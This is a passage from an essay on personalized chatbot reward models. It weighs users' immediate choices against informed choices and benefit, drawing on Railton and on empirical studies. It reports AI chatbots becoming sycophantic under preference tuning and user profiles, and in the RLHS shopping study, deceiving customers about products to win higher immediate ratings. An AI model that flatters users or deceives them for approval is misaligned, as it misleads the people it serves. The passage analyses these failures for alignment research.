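A climber may have the right to attempt a dangerous route alone and still be making a mistake. The rock may be looser than it looks, or the climber may care less about the summit than they think. A single standard for all users could miss such mistakes because they concern what is good for one particular person, and a score that reproduces whatever the climber chooses would certainly miss them.

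Suppose Maya shows a chatbot her plan to open a café. Response A calls the plan inspiring, and response B points out that rent would take most of her expected income. If she picks A after reading both, A is her *current choice*, the kind of choice reward models usually learn from. Her *informed choice* is the response she would pick if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them over. The response that *benefits* her is the one that leaves her better off. All three can vary between users. For example, someone who only daydreams about opening a café may lose nothing by getting response A.

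An informed choice usually benefits the person who makes it, but Maya might open the café knowing it will lose money, to give her brother a job. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that theories of well-being have traditionally allowed for informed self-sacrifice by counting only some of a person's informed desires towards their own good.

### A traveller who wants milk

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) defines a person's good as what an informed version of that person would want for them. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, but clear fluids would help.

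Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, history and surroundings, can vividly imagine every option, and makes no errors in reasoning about how to achieve his ends. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want Lonnie to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself would be a poor guide, because he has no use for the information Lonnie lacks. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. On this view, a person's good is whatever they would want themselves to pursue if they fully understood their own situation.

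The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, such as his dehydration and how his stomach handles milk. Lonnie-Plus recommends them because of those facts, and his advice isn't what makes them good. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might give an event a probability of one fifth, but that number is right because of the laws of physics rather than the physicist's opinion.

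A score can therefore differ between users and still be an estimate of a fact. Let g(A, u) be how good response A is for user u. It may be high for Maya and low for Tom, just as their weights differ, and neither value depends on what anyone believes about it. A user-conditioned score r(A, u) could be an estimate of g(A, u). If it were, it could predict every choice Maya makes and still be wrong about how good the responses are for her.

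A user's tastes help determine g. Lonnie-Plus takes into account how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids and whether he could learn to like them. When a user is choosing a cat's name, whether they like it may be nearly the only fact that matters, so an informed self would have little to add. If several options appeal equally to the informed self, Railton counts them as equally good. He also expects people with similar constitutions and circumstances to have similar interests. If he is right, a model could learn something about what is good for one person from what happened to similar people.

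People also learn what is in their interest from experience. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys a 7-Up because he recognizes the sign in a shop window, and he feels better. After a few such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton thinks this kind of learning ordinarily makes people better judges of their own interests than outsiders are. But such learning is unreliable when results are slow or indirect, and some people never discover their most basic interests. An annotator who rates a response right after reading it has had no chance to learn this way.

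### An adviser nobody can consult

Full information might change Lonnie so much that his informed self would no longer be a good guide to his life. If Maya could vividly imagine every possible career, she might find cafés dull, but it isn't obvious why that boredom should count against the actual Maya's plan. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces this worry to the intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends.

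Asking what the informed self would want in the actual person's place is meant to avoid this problem. Railton admits that an informed self may be unable to set its own desires aside, but he treats this as a measurement problem, like the way asking people about their preferences can change them. That doesn't fully answer the worry that the informed self may lack the authority to judge, even if its wishes are measured well.

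Railton's other suggestion is more useful to a developer. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. That seems clear, even though nobody knows what he would want if he knew everything. Railton hopes to reach full information by adding facts a few at a time, but this works only if the order of learning doesn't matter, which he calls a big "if". *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. A developer doesn't need the user to be fully informed. If someone tells Maya about the rent and asks her again, she is still recognizably Maya, and her new answer is better evidence of her informed choice than her old one.

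The philosopher David Enoch has asked why informed desires should count for more than uninformed ones. In the example that Sobel discusses, replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to improve. Likewise, if things are good for people because they want them, correcting those wants seems pointless, unless the philosophers who correct them are secretly aiming at a good that doesn't depend on wanting.

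Sobel replies that a desire is for an option, and an uninformed person has the wrong idea of what the option is like. Someone testing which ice cream they like best gets a better answer by cleansing their palate between flavours, even though their favourite depends only on their liking. On either view, Maya benefits from hearing about the rent, because correcting her mistake brings her choice closer to what is good for her.

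It may still seem paternalistic for a developer to score responses by what is good for the user. Even if clear fluids are good for Lonnie, it doesn't follow that anyone may take away his milk. Sobel (1998) points out in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* that some philosophers think morality requires us to promote something on a person's behalf, usually well-being, while others think it requires us to respect something about the person. The developer is also an outsider, and Railton expects outsiders to be worse judges of what is good for a person than that person is.

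The strength of this objection depends on what the chatbot does. Lonnie still makes the decision if it tells him that milk will make him worse and then tells him where to buy some, but the chatbot has decided for him if it pretends that the shops are shut. Response B gives Maya information she needs for her own decision and response A leaves it out, so rewarding B is hardly paternalistic. The objection is much stronger if she already knows about the rent and the chatbot keeps steering her away from the café.

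It is also stronger when the developer has guessed from personal data what is good for a user. Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM-X participants how acceptable they found various ways of personalizing a model. Methods that rely on users' explicit judgements or stated preferences averaged 74.2 out of 100, and methods that infer what users want without asking averaged 52.5. Inference from psychological characteristics or physiological responses was among the least acceptable.

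### Rewarding agreement

A user can choose a sycophantic response in the moment even though it does badly by the other two standards. In PRISM-X, the two models tuned on people's choices scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on the automated grader's ten-point scale than the models without that tuning. They also scored 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which includes claiming shared experiences and acting as a friend instead of a tool.

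With length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings out of 100 were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 1.11 points higher for each extra point of relationship-seeking. Multiplying these by the tuned models' increases in each trait gives about 1.1 points for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. The same calculation gives 2.2 points for specificity. So if these associations are causal, the tuned models gained more from being specific than from sycophancy and relationship-seeking combined.

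One of the two was the pooled model, so pooling people's choices does not protect against sycophancy. Sycophancy also tended to build up during conversations. When a participant became more flattering or agreeable, the chatbot tended to do the same on its next turn, and the reverse held too.

A preference for agreement isn't always a preference for sycophancy, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore labelled whether users' claims were valid before judging the responses to them. They measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one. They did this for votes from Chatbot Arena, crowdworkers' choices from HH-RLHF, and choices from Community Alignment, whose annotators were in five countries.

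| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fit the view that people mostly like agreement when it is warranted. Chatbot Arena doesn't, at least when users are wrong about how they have treated someone. But even a reward model trained on a dataset full of valid claims might learn that agreement is good in general.

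A developer could try to avoid the problem by having a language model use a written rubric to judge what is good for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested rubrics for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model on each rubric and on a rubric for the opposite value. Models trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. The result still shows that a score meant to track users' good can reward agreement instead.

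### Profiles in the prompt

Personal information can make language models more sycophantic even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement with an invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

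The effect of the profile shrank to 3.87 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message. Without any profile, long conversations containing a user's personal details raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the conversations came from a different user. The researchers designed the messages to invite agreement, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often they flatter real users.

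Without a user profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they weren't open to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who signalled that they were. Users who don't want to be corrected are the most likely to choose differently once informed, so it is worrying that models correct them least.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 38 American students, who each made an average of about 90 ordinary requests to a chatbot over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice about personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

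Adding a memory profile based on a student's conversations raised the rate of sycophancy by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points when it had the conversations themselves, but it also rose by 15 points with synthetic conversations unrelated to the student. Some of the apparent effect of personalization may therefore come from giving a model a long prompt. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalize, which may have mattered more than their contents. How accurately a model had guessed the student's personality made no significant difference.

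Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and had students rate how closely each explanation matched their own views. Conversation history alone didn't bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' views, but the explanations did move closer when the model had inferred those views accurately. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) likewise found that adding memories of the user made all four models in their table less likely to resist users' false statements and one-sided moral claims.

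A model can still use what it knows about Maya. Jain and colleagues suggest that it could consider how she sees herself while giving constructive advice. If her profile shows that she has never run a business, the chatbot could explain the problem with the rent in more detail.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

One way to get closer to informed choices is to let people see the consequences before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this for shopping advice. When a customer rates a chatbot immediately, they have to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess:

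immediate value = average utility, given what the customer now believes

hindsight value = average utility, given what actually happens

Suppose Tom needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable television at the best price would be worth 1 to him, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. The chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K, and Tom is 90% sure it's true. Before he buys, this advice seems worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 to him, while honest advice to buy nothing seems worth 0. After he buys the television, the false advice turns out to be worth −1.

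Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings that a simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome. Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to deceive, because false claims about the product can't improve a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims.

They then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

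| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, but their hindsight ratings differed by more than a point. This is good evidence that people can choose without taking into account something they would care about as soon as they learned of it. The hindsight rating is closer to an informed choice, but only for buyers and only about one fact. People who bought nothing didn't find out whether they had missed a suitable product.

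The researchers assigned the requirements and defined utility as meeting them cheaply, so the utility figures don't establish benefit in Railton's sense. A real customer might find that 8K makes no visible difference in a small living room.

### When experience changes the judge

Longer use reveals things that a single purchase can't. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned participants to the versions.

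In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage. The researchers conclude that short-term preferences of the kind used in training overestimate people's long-term approval of this behaviour. Because the relationship-seeking versions still rated slightly higher, later ratings would have reduced the reward for this behaviour but not turned it into a penalty. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had no effect on these ratings.

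The later ratings seem closer to informed choices, because by then participants knew what it was like to talk to the chatbot every day. But those in the relationship-seeking groups also reported more sadness when conversations ended and stronger intentions to seek AI companionship, even though they were enjoying it less. It is unclear which of these reactions an informed self would endorse. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the general problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable. If using a chatbot changes what people want from it, asking them again afterwards doesn't simply reveal what they would have wanted all along.

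Measuring benefit directly avoids some of this difficulty. In the four-week trial, using the chatbot brought no discernible improvement in psychosocial health, whatever participants thought of it. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a positive effect from one session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the treatment group and 7.26 in the control group. That comparison was exploratory and covered only the 173 people who answered the one-month questionnaire. Counting less distress as a benefit is also plausible after a breakup but wouldn't be for every kind of sadness.

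Evidence covering a full year is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to explain the link. The study was observational, so the link may also reflect people turning to chatbots more as their lives got worse.

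Even a good trial doesn't supply what a personal score of benefit needs. Let Y(u, A) be how well user u fares after receiving response A. The quantity to learn is

benefit of A over B for u = Y(u, A) − Y(u, B)

Maya can compare two responses side by side and choose one, but she can experience the following month after only one of them. A researcher therefore sees only one outcome for each person and has to estimate the other from similar people. In the breakup trial, the groups' average improvements differed by 2.58 points, but individual changes within each group had a standard deviation of around 10. The chatbot may have helped everyone slightly, or helped some people a great deal and made others worse.

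## Combining a shared score with a personal one

Few developers can follow users for a month to find out which responses helped them. It is easier to check some things about a response, such as whether a date is right, and to learn the rest from people's choices. One way to combine the two is to add a shared component to a personal one:

r(A, u) = q(A) + d(A, u)

Here q(A) is the same for every user, and d(A, u) varies from user to user. If q measured quality and d measured taste, one model could support both interpretations of a reward score.

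### Splitting a score in two

Weighted-feature models already contain this sum of a shared score and a personal one. Maya's and Tom's weights average 0.6 for detail and 1 for warmth, which gives the thorough response a shared score of 1.2 and the kind one a shared score of 1. Subtracting the shared score from Maya's or Tom's own score leaves the personal part.

But users' choices don't determine how the total score splits into the shared q and the personal d. For each response, we can add any number to q and subtract it from every user's d without changing any user's total, so the model predicts the same choices. To get a single q, the developer has to add a convention, and a natural one is that the personal components for each response average zero across users. Then q(A) is the average of all users' scores for response A, so it describes the population's preferences.

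That average can be higher for a false answer than for a true one. Suppose Priya, Joe and Lena each ask whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It isn't, but many people believe it is. The table shows how much higher each person scores the true answer than the myth, and two ways of splitting those differences.

| | Total difference | Split so that personal parts average zero | Split with Lena as the reference |
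|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's personal part | −1.0 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Joe's personal part | −2.0 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Lena's personal part | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Shared part | – | −0.9 | 0.3 |

Under either split, Priya chooses the true answer 27% of the time, Joe 12% and Lena 57%. But the shared score is higher for the myth under one split and higher for the truth under the other. A developer would have a good reason to take Lena as the reference only if they knew she was right, which the choices don't show.

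More data wouldn't help, because a million users with the same mix of beliefs would give the same −0.9, only more precisely. A pooled reward model would also favour the myth, but by 0.75. The figures differ because, as Barreto and colleagues explain, a pooled model fits the average opinion (here, a 32% chance of choosing the truth) rather than the average score.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model whose shared part is a starting point. As in a reward-feature model, each user has personal weights, but these start at the same values for everyone. Training adjusts the weights in a few steps on some of a user's choices, then tests the result on other choices by the same user. Over many users, this shifts the starting values so that a few steps are enough to fit the weights to a user well. The model adapted to new users better than the earlier methods they compared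 it with.

The starting weights supply a q and the adjustments supply a d, but that q is a good starting point for learning what people like, not a measure of quality. Training also gives extra weight to users whose preferences are hard to learn. As a rough illustration, counting Lena four times would move the average in the example from −0.9 to −0.3, and counting her more than ten times would make it favour the truth. If Lena were the only one who believed the myth, the extra weight would push the shared score towards the myth.

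### An outside anchor

So before anyone can read q as quality, something other than people's preferences has to fix it. Developers already have such an anchor for mathematics and code. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes it, replaces the learned reward with a check against a known answer:

q(A) = 1 if A matches the correct answer, and 0 if it doesn't

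A proof checker or a set of software tests can do the same job. For the Great Wall, the anchor could be a good reference work or an astronomer.

Every anchor has gaps. A proof checker confirms that a proof is valid but not that it proves what the user needed. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and reference works go out of date. Experts can share a misconception, although a developer can ask for their evidence instead of counting their votes.

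Many requests have no exact check. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that a response can meet some of an instruction's requirements and miss others, which makes pass-or-fail scoring too coarse. The paper looks for a reward that needs only the prompt and the response. Such a reward could reflect whether a summary has the headings the user asked for. It could still miss the Great Wall myth, because a checking model trained on people's writing may have learned the myth.

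Anchoring q also doesn't change which response gets the higher total for each user. If the developer sets the truth's advantage in q at 2 and d can still fit each user's choices freely, d becomes −3 for Priya, −4 for Joe and −1.7 for Lena. The totals are −1, −2 and 0.3, as before. A language model trained on them would still learn to tell Priya and Joe the myth, even though q can now fairly be called quality.

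The developer therefore has to limit d as well. Multiplying every personal component by 0.4 would give the truthful answer the higher total for all three users, by 0.8, 0.4 and 1.32. It would also weaken Joe's harmless preference for short answers by the same proportion.

A better method is to fit d only to pairs in which both responses pass the check. The model then never learns from Joe's choice of the myth over the truth, but it can still learn that he likes short answers. If Joe prefers bold claims to careful ones, and myths tend to be bold, his personal component will still score the myth higher, but the difference should be much smaller, so the shared component is more likely to outweigh it.

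When both responses are correct, the check gives them the same q. Most users may still prefer one of them, perhaps because it is clearer or because it flatters them. If the developer adds this average preference to q, q again mixes correctness with taste. It would be cleaner to keep the average preference as a separate term and treat only the checked part as quality.

### Correctness first, then taste

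The developer can also apply the scores in a *strict order* instead of adding them. A response first has to pass the shared check, and the developer uses the personal score only to choose among the responses that pass. When a user asks for a cat's name, every sensible response passes, so the choice depends on the user's taste. If no response passes, the developer needs a fallback, such as having the model answer "I don't know."

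Suppose Joe asks for a summary of a company's annual report. Response A is accurate but dull, while response B is lively but gets a figure wrong. The shared score puts A ahead by 2, and Joe's personal score puts B ahead by 3. B wins if the scores are added, but A wins under the strict order. A is clearly the better choice if the wrong figure is the company's debt. But if it is the number of pages in an appendix, Joe might reasonably want B, and a check that rejects every response with an error is too strict.

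The sum can allow for the size of a mistake, but it has to weigh errors against enjoyment. Personal scores don't provide a fair way to do that, for the same reason that Ana's and Ben's scores couldn't be added up. If Priya enjoys lively writing as much as Joe does but chooses it half as consistently, her personal score puts B ahead by only 1.5, so she gets the accurate summary and he gets the one with the wrong figure. A difference in consistency seems a bad reason to tell two people different things about a company's debt. The strict order avoids this problem because it uses only the order in which each user's scores rank the responses.

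It is hard to keep correctness strictly ahead of personal preference in training. Suppose a response earns nothing if it fails a correctness check and 1 + s if it passes, where s is a personal score between 0 and 1. A plain style that is always correct and has an s of 0.5 earns 1.5. A style that the user loves, with an s of 0.9, might be correct only 90% of the time. It earns 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 on average, so training favours the less accurate style. Cutting the personal bonus to a tenth makes the plain style earn more, 1.05 to 0.98. But the style the user loves could still earn more if its accuracy were closer to 100%, so I would not call any version of this reward strictly ordered.

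### Training for correctness and style together

Some recent experiments train models for verified correctness and another quality at the same time. Verifiable rewards don't measure how human a response sounds, and imitating human examples doesn't optimize for correctness, so *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains two models together. One writes responses, and the other learns to tell them from human-written ones. The first model is rewarded when its responses pass the correctness check and when they are hard to distinguish from human writing.

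The style signal in that method comes from people in general. A developer could make it personal by using one user's writing as the examples. But if Joe's writing repeats the Great Wall myth, a response that corrects it sounds less like Joe, and the two rewards conflict again.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) studies personas, which are descriptions of the character a model should adopt. It notes that research on verifiable rewards has concentrated on average performance and paid little attention to what happens when the persona changes. The paper aims to preserve a model's ability to express a persona while training it on answers that can be checked. This matters for personalization because a model could become accurate by answering everyone in the same flat style.

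Putting correctness first need not reduce personalization much, at least where factual and personal questions are easy to tell apart. For example, Sun and colleagues' mixed repair recovered most of the factual answers and barely worsened the personal ones.

### Personalization within bounds

A strict order gives a lot of power to whoever sets the check. If Priya, Joe and Lena voted on the Great Wall, the myth would pass by two to one, so a factual check should rest on evidence. Evidence alone can't settle whether a chatbot may write a cruel joke or argue for an extreme political party, so the main question in those cases is who decides.

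Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three tiers of rules for personalization. The law rules out some content for everybody, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each organization sets its own limits, so one developer might allow a chatbot with far-left or far-right values and another might permit only centrist ones. Users can personalize whatever remains, such as reading level and style. A policy in a lower tier can't override one in a higher tier.

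An earlier version, *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail on who does what. It makes the company that provides the model responsible for the legal limits, and lets that company or the one that builds an application on the model add optional rules. These rules can require behavior as well as prohibit it, for example by making a chatbot present several viewpoints on whether to legalize cannabis. The response to a violation can differ by tier, with refusals for illegal requests and perhaps a warning or an offer of support for the rest.

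The proposal mainly concerns harm and law. Telling Joe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon breaks no law, so only an organization's own rule would prevent it. Kirk and colleagues also note that limits set by the provider of a widely used model reach every application built on it, which they call both an opportunity and a threat. A mistake in the provider's checks would affect all of those applications too.

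### What OpenAI lets users change

Developers now publish many of these limits themselves in *model specs*, documents that describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to release these documents with little independent guidance on how to write them.

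OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This division of authority resembles the three tiers, though with OpenAI's own boundaries at the top.

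In OpenAI's Model Spec, a rule's level determines how easily users can override it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Root-level rules come only from the Spec itself, and users can't override them. Users can override user-level principles by asking explicitly. Guidelines are weak defaults that can give way without an explicit request. OpenAI can also change a rule's level, as it did in the October revision, which moved a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level.

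Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style would follow users' preferences more closely. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted material, such as an instruction to love humanity, was never about style.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, discussed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, made "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" user-level principles, which means users could set them aside. There are good reasons to allow this, since someone may want a one-sided speech for a debate or a game with a character who lies. But those users know what they are asking for. Joe thinks the Great Wall myth is true, so his past choices of it aren't a request for a lie. A personal reward model that learned to give him the myth would treat his mistaken belief as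 an instruction.

Mowshowitz writes that the October revision also adds guidance for models to use memories and earlier conversations without overgeneralizing from them or letting them override the details of a request. Models should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, and may raise that information, but they shouldn't treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made. Under this rule, a model could tell Maya about the rent on her café but couldn't act as though she had already given up the plan.

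Some limits depend on who the user is, but the user can't choose them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. A user's age therefore changes which responses pass the check, even if a 14-year-old wants to be treated as an adult. Other limits apply to the company. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to never using hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

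OpenAI has also compared its rules with public opinion. It told a model to apply the Spec when ranking responses, and reported in August 2025 that people agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time and that agreement was high on honesty. The model had already trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. Such agreement suggests that people accept a rule about honesty, but it isn't evidence that a particular answer is true.

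Published rules also describe only how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI says that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen).
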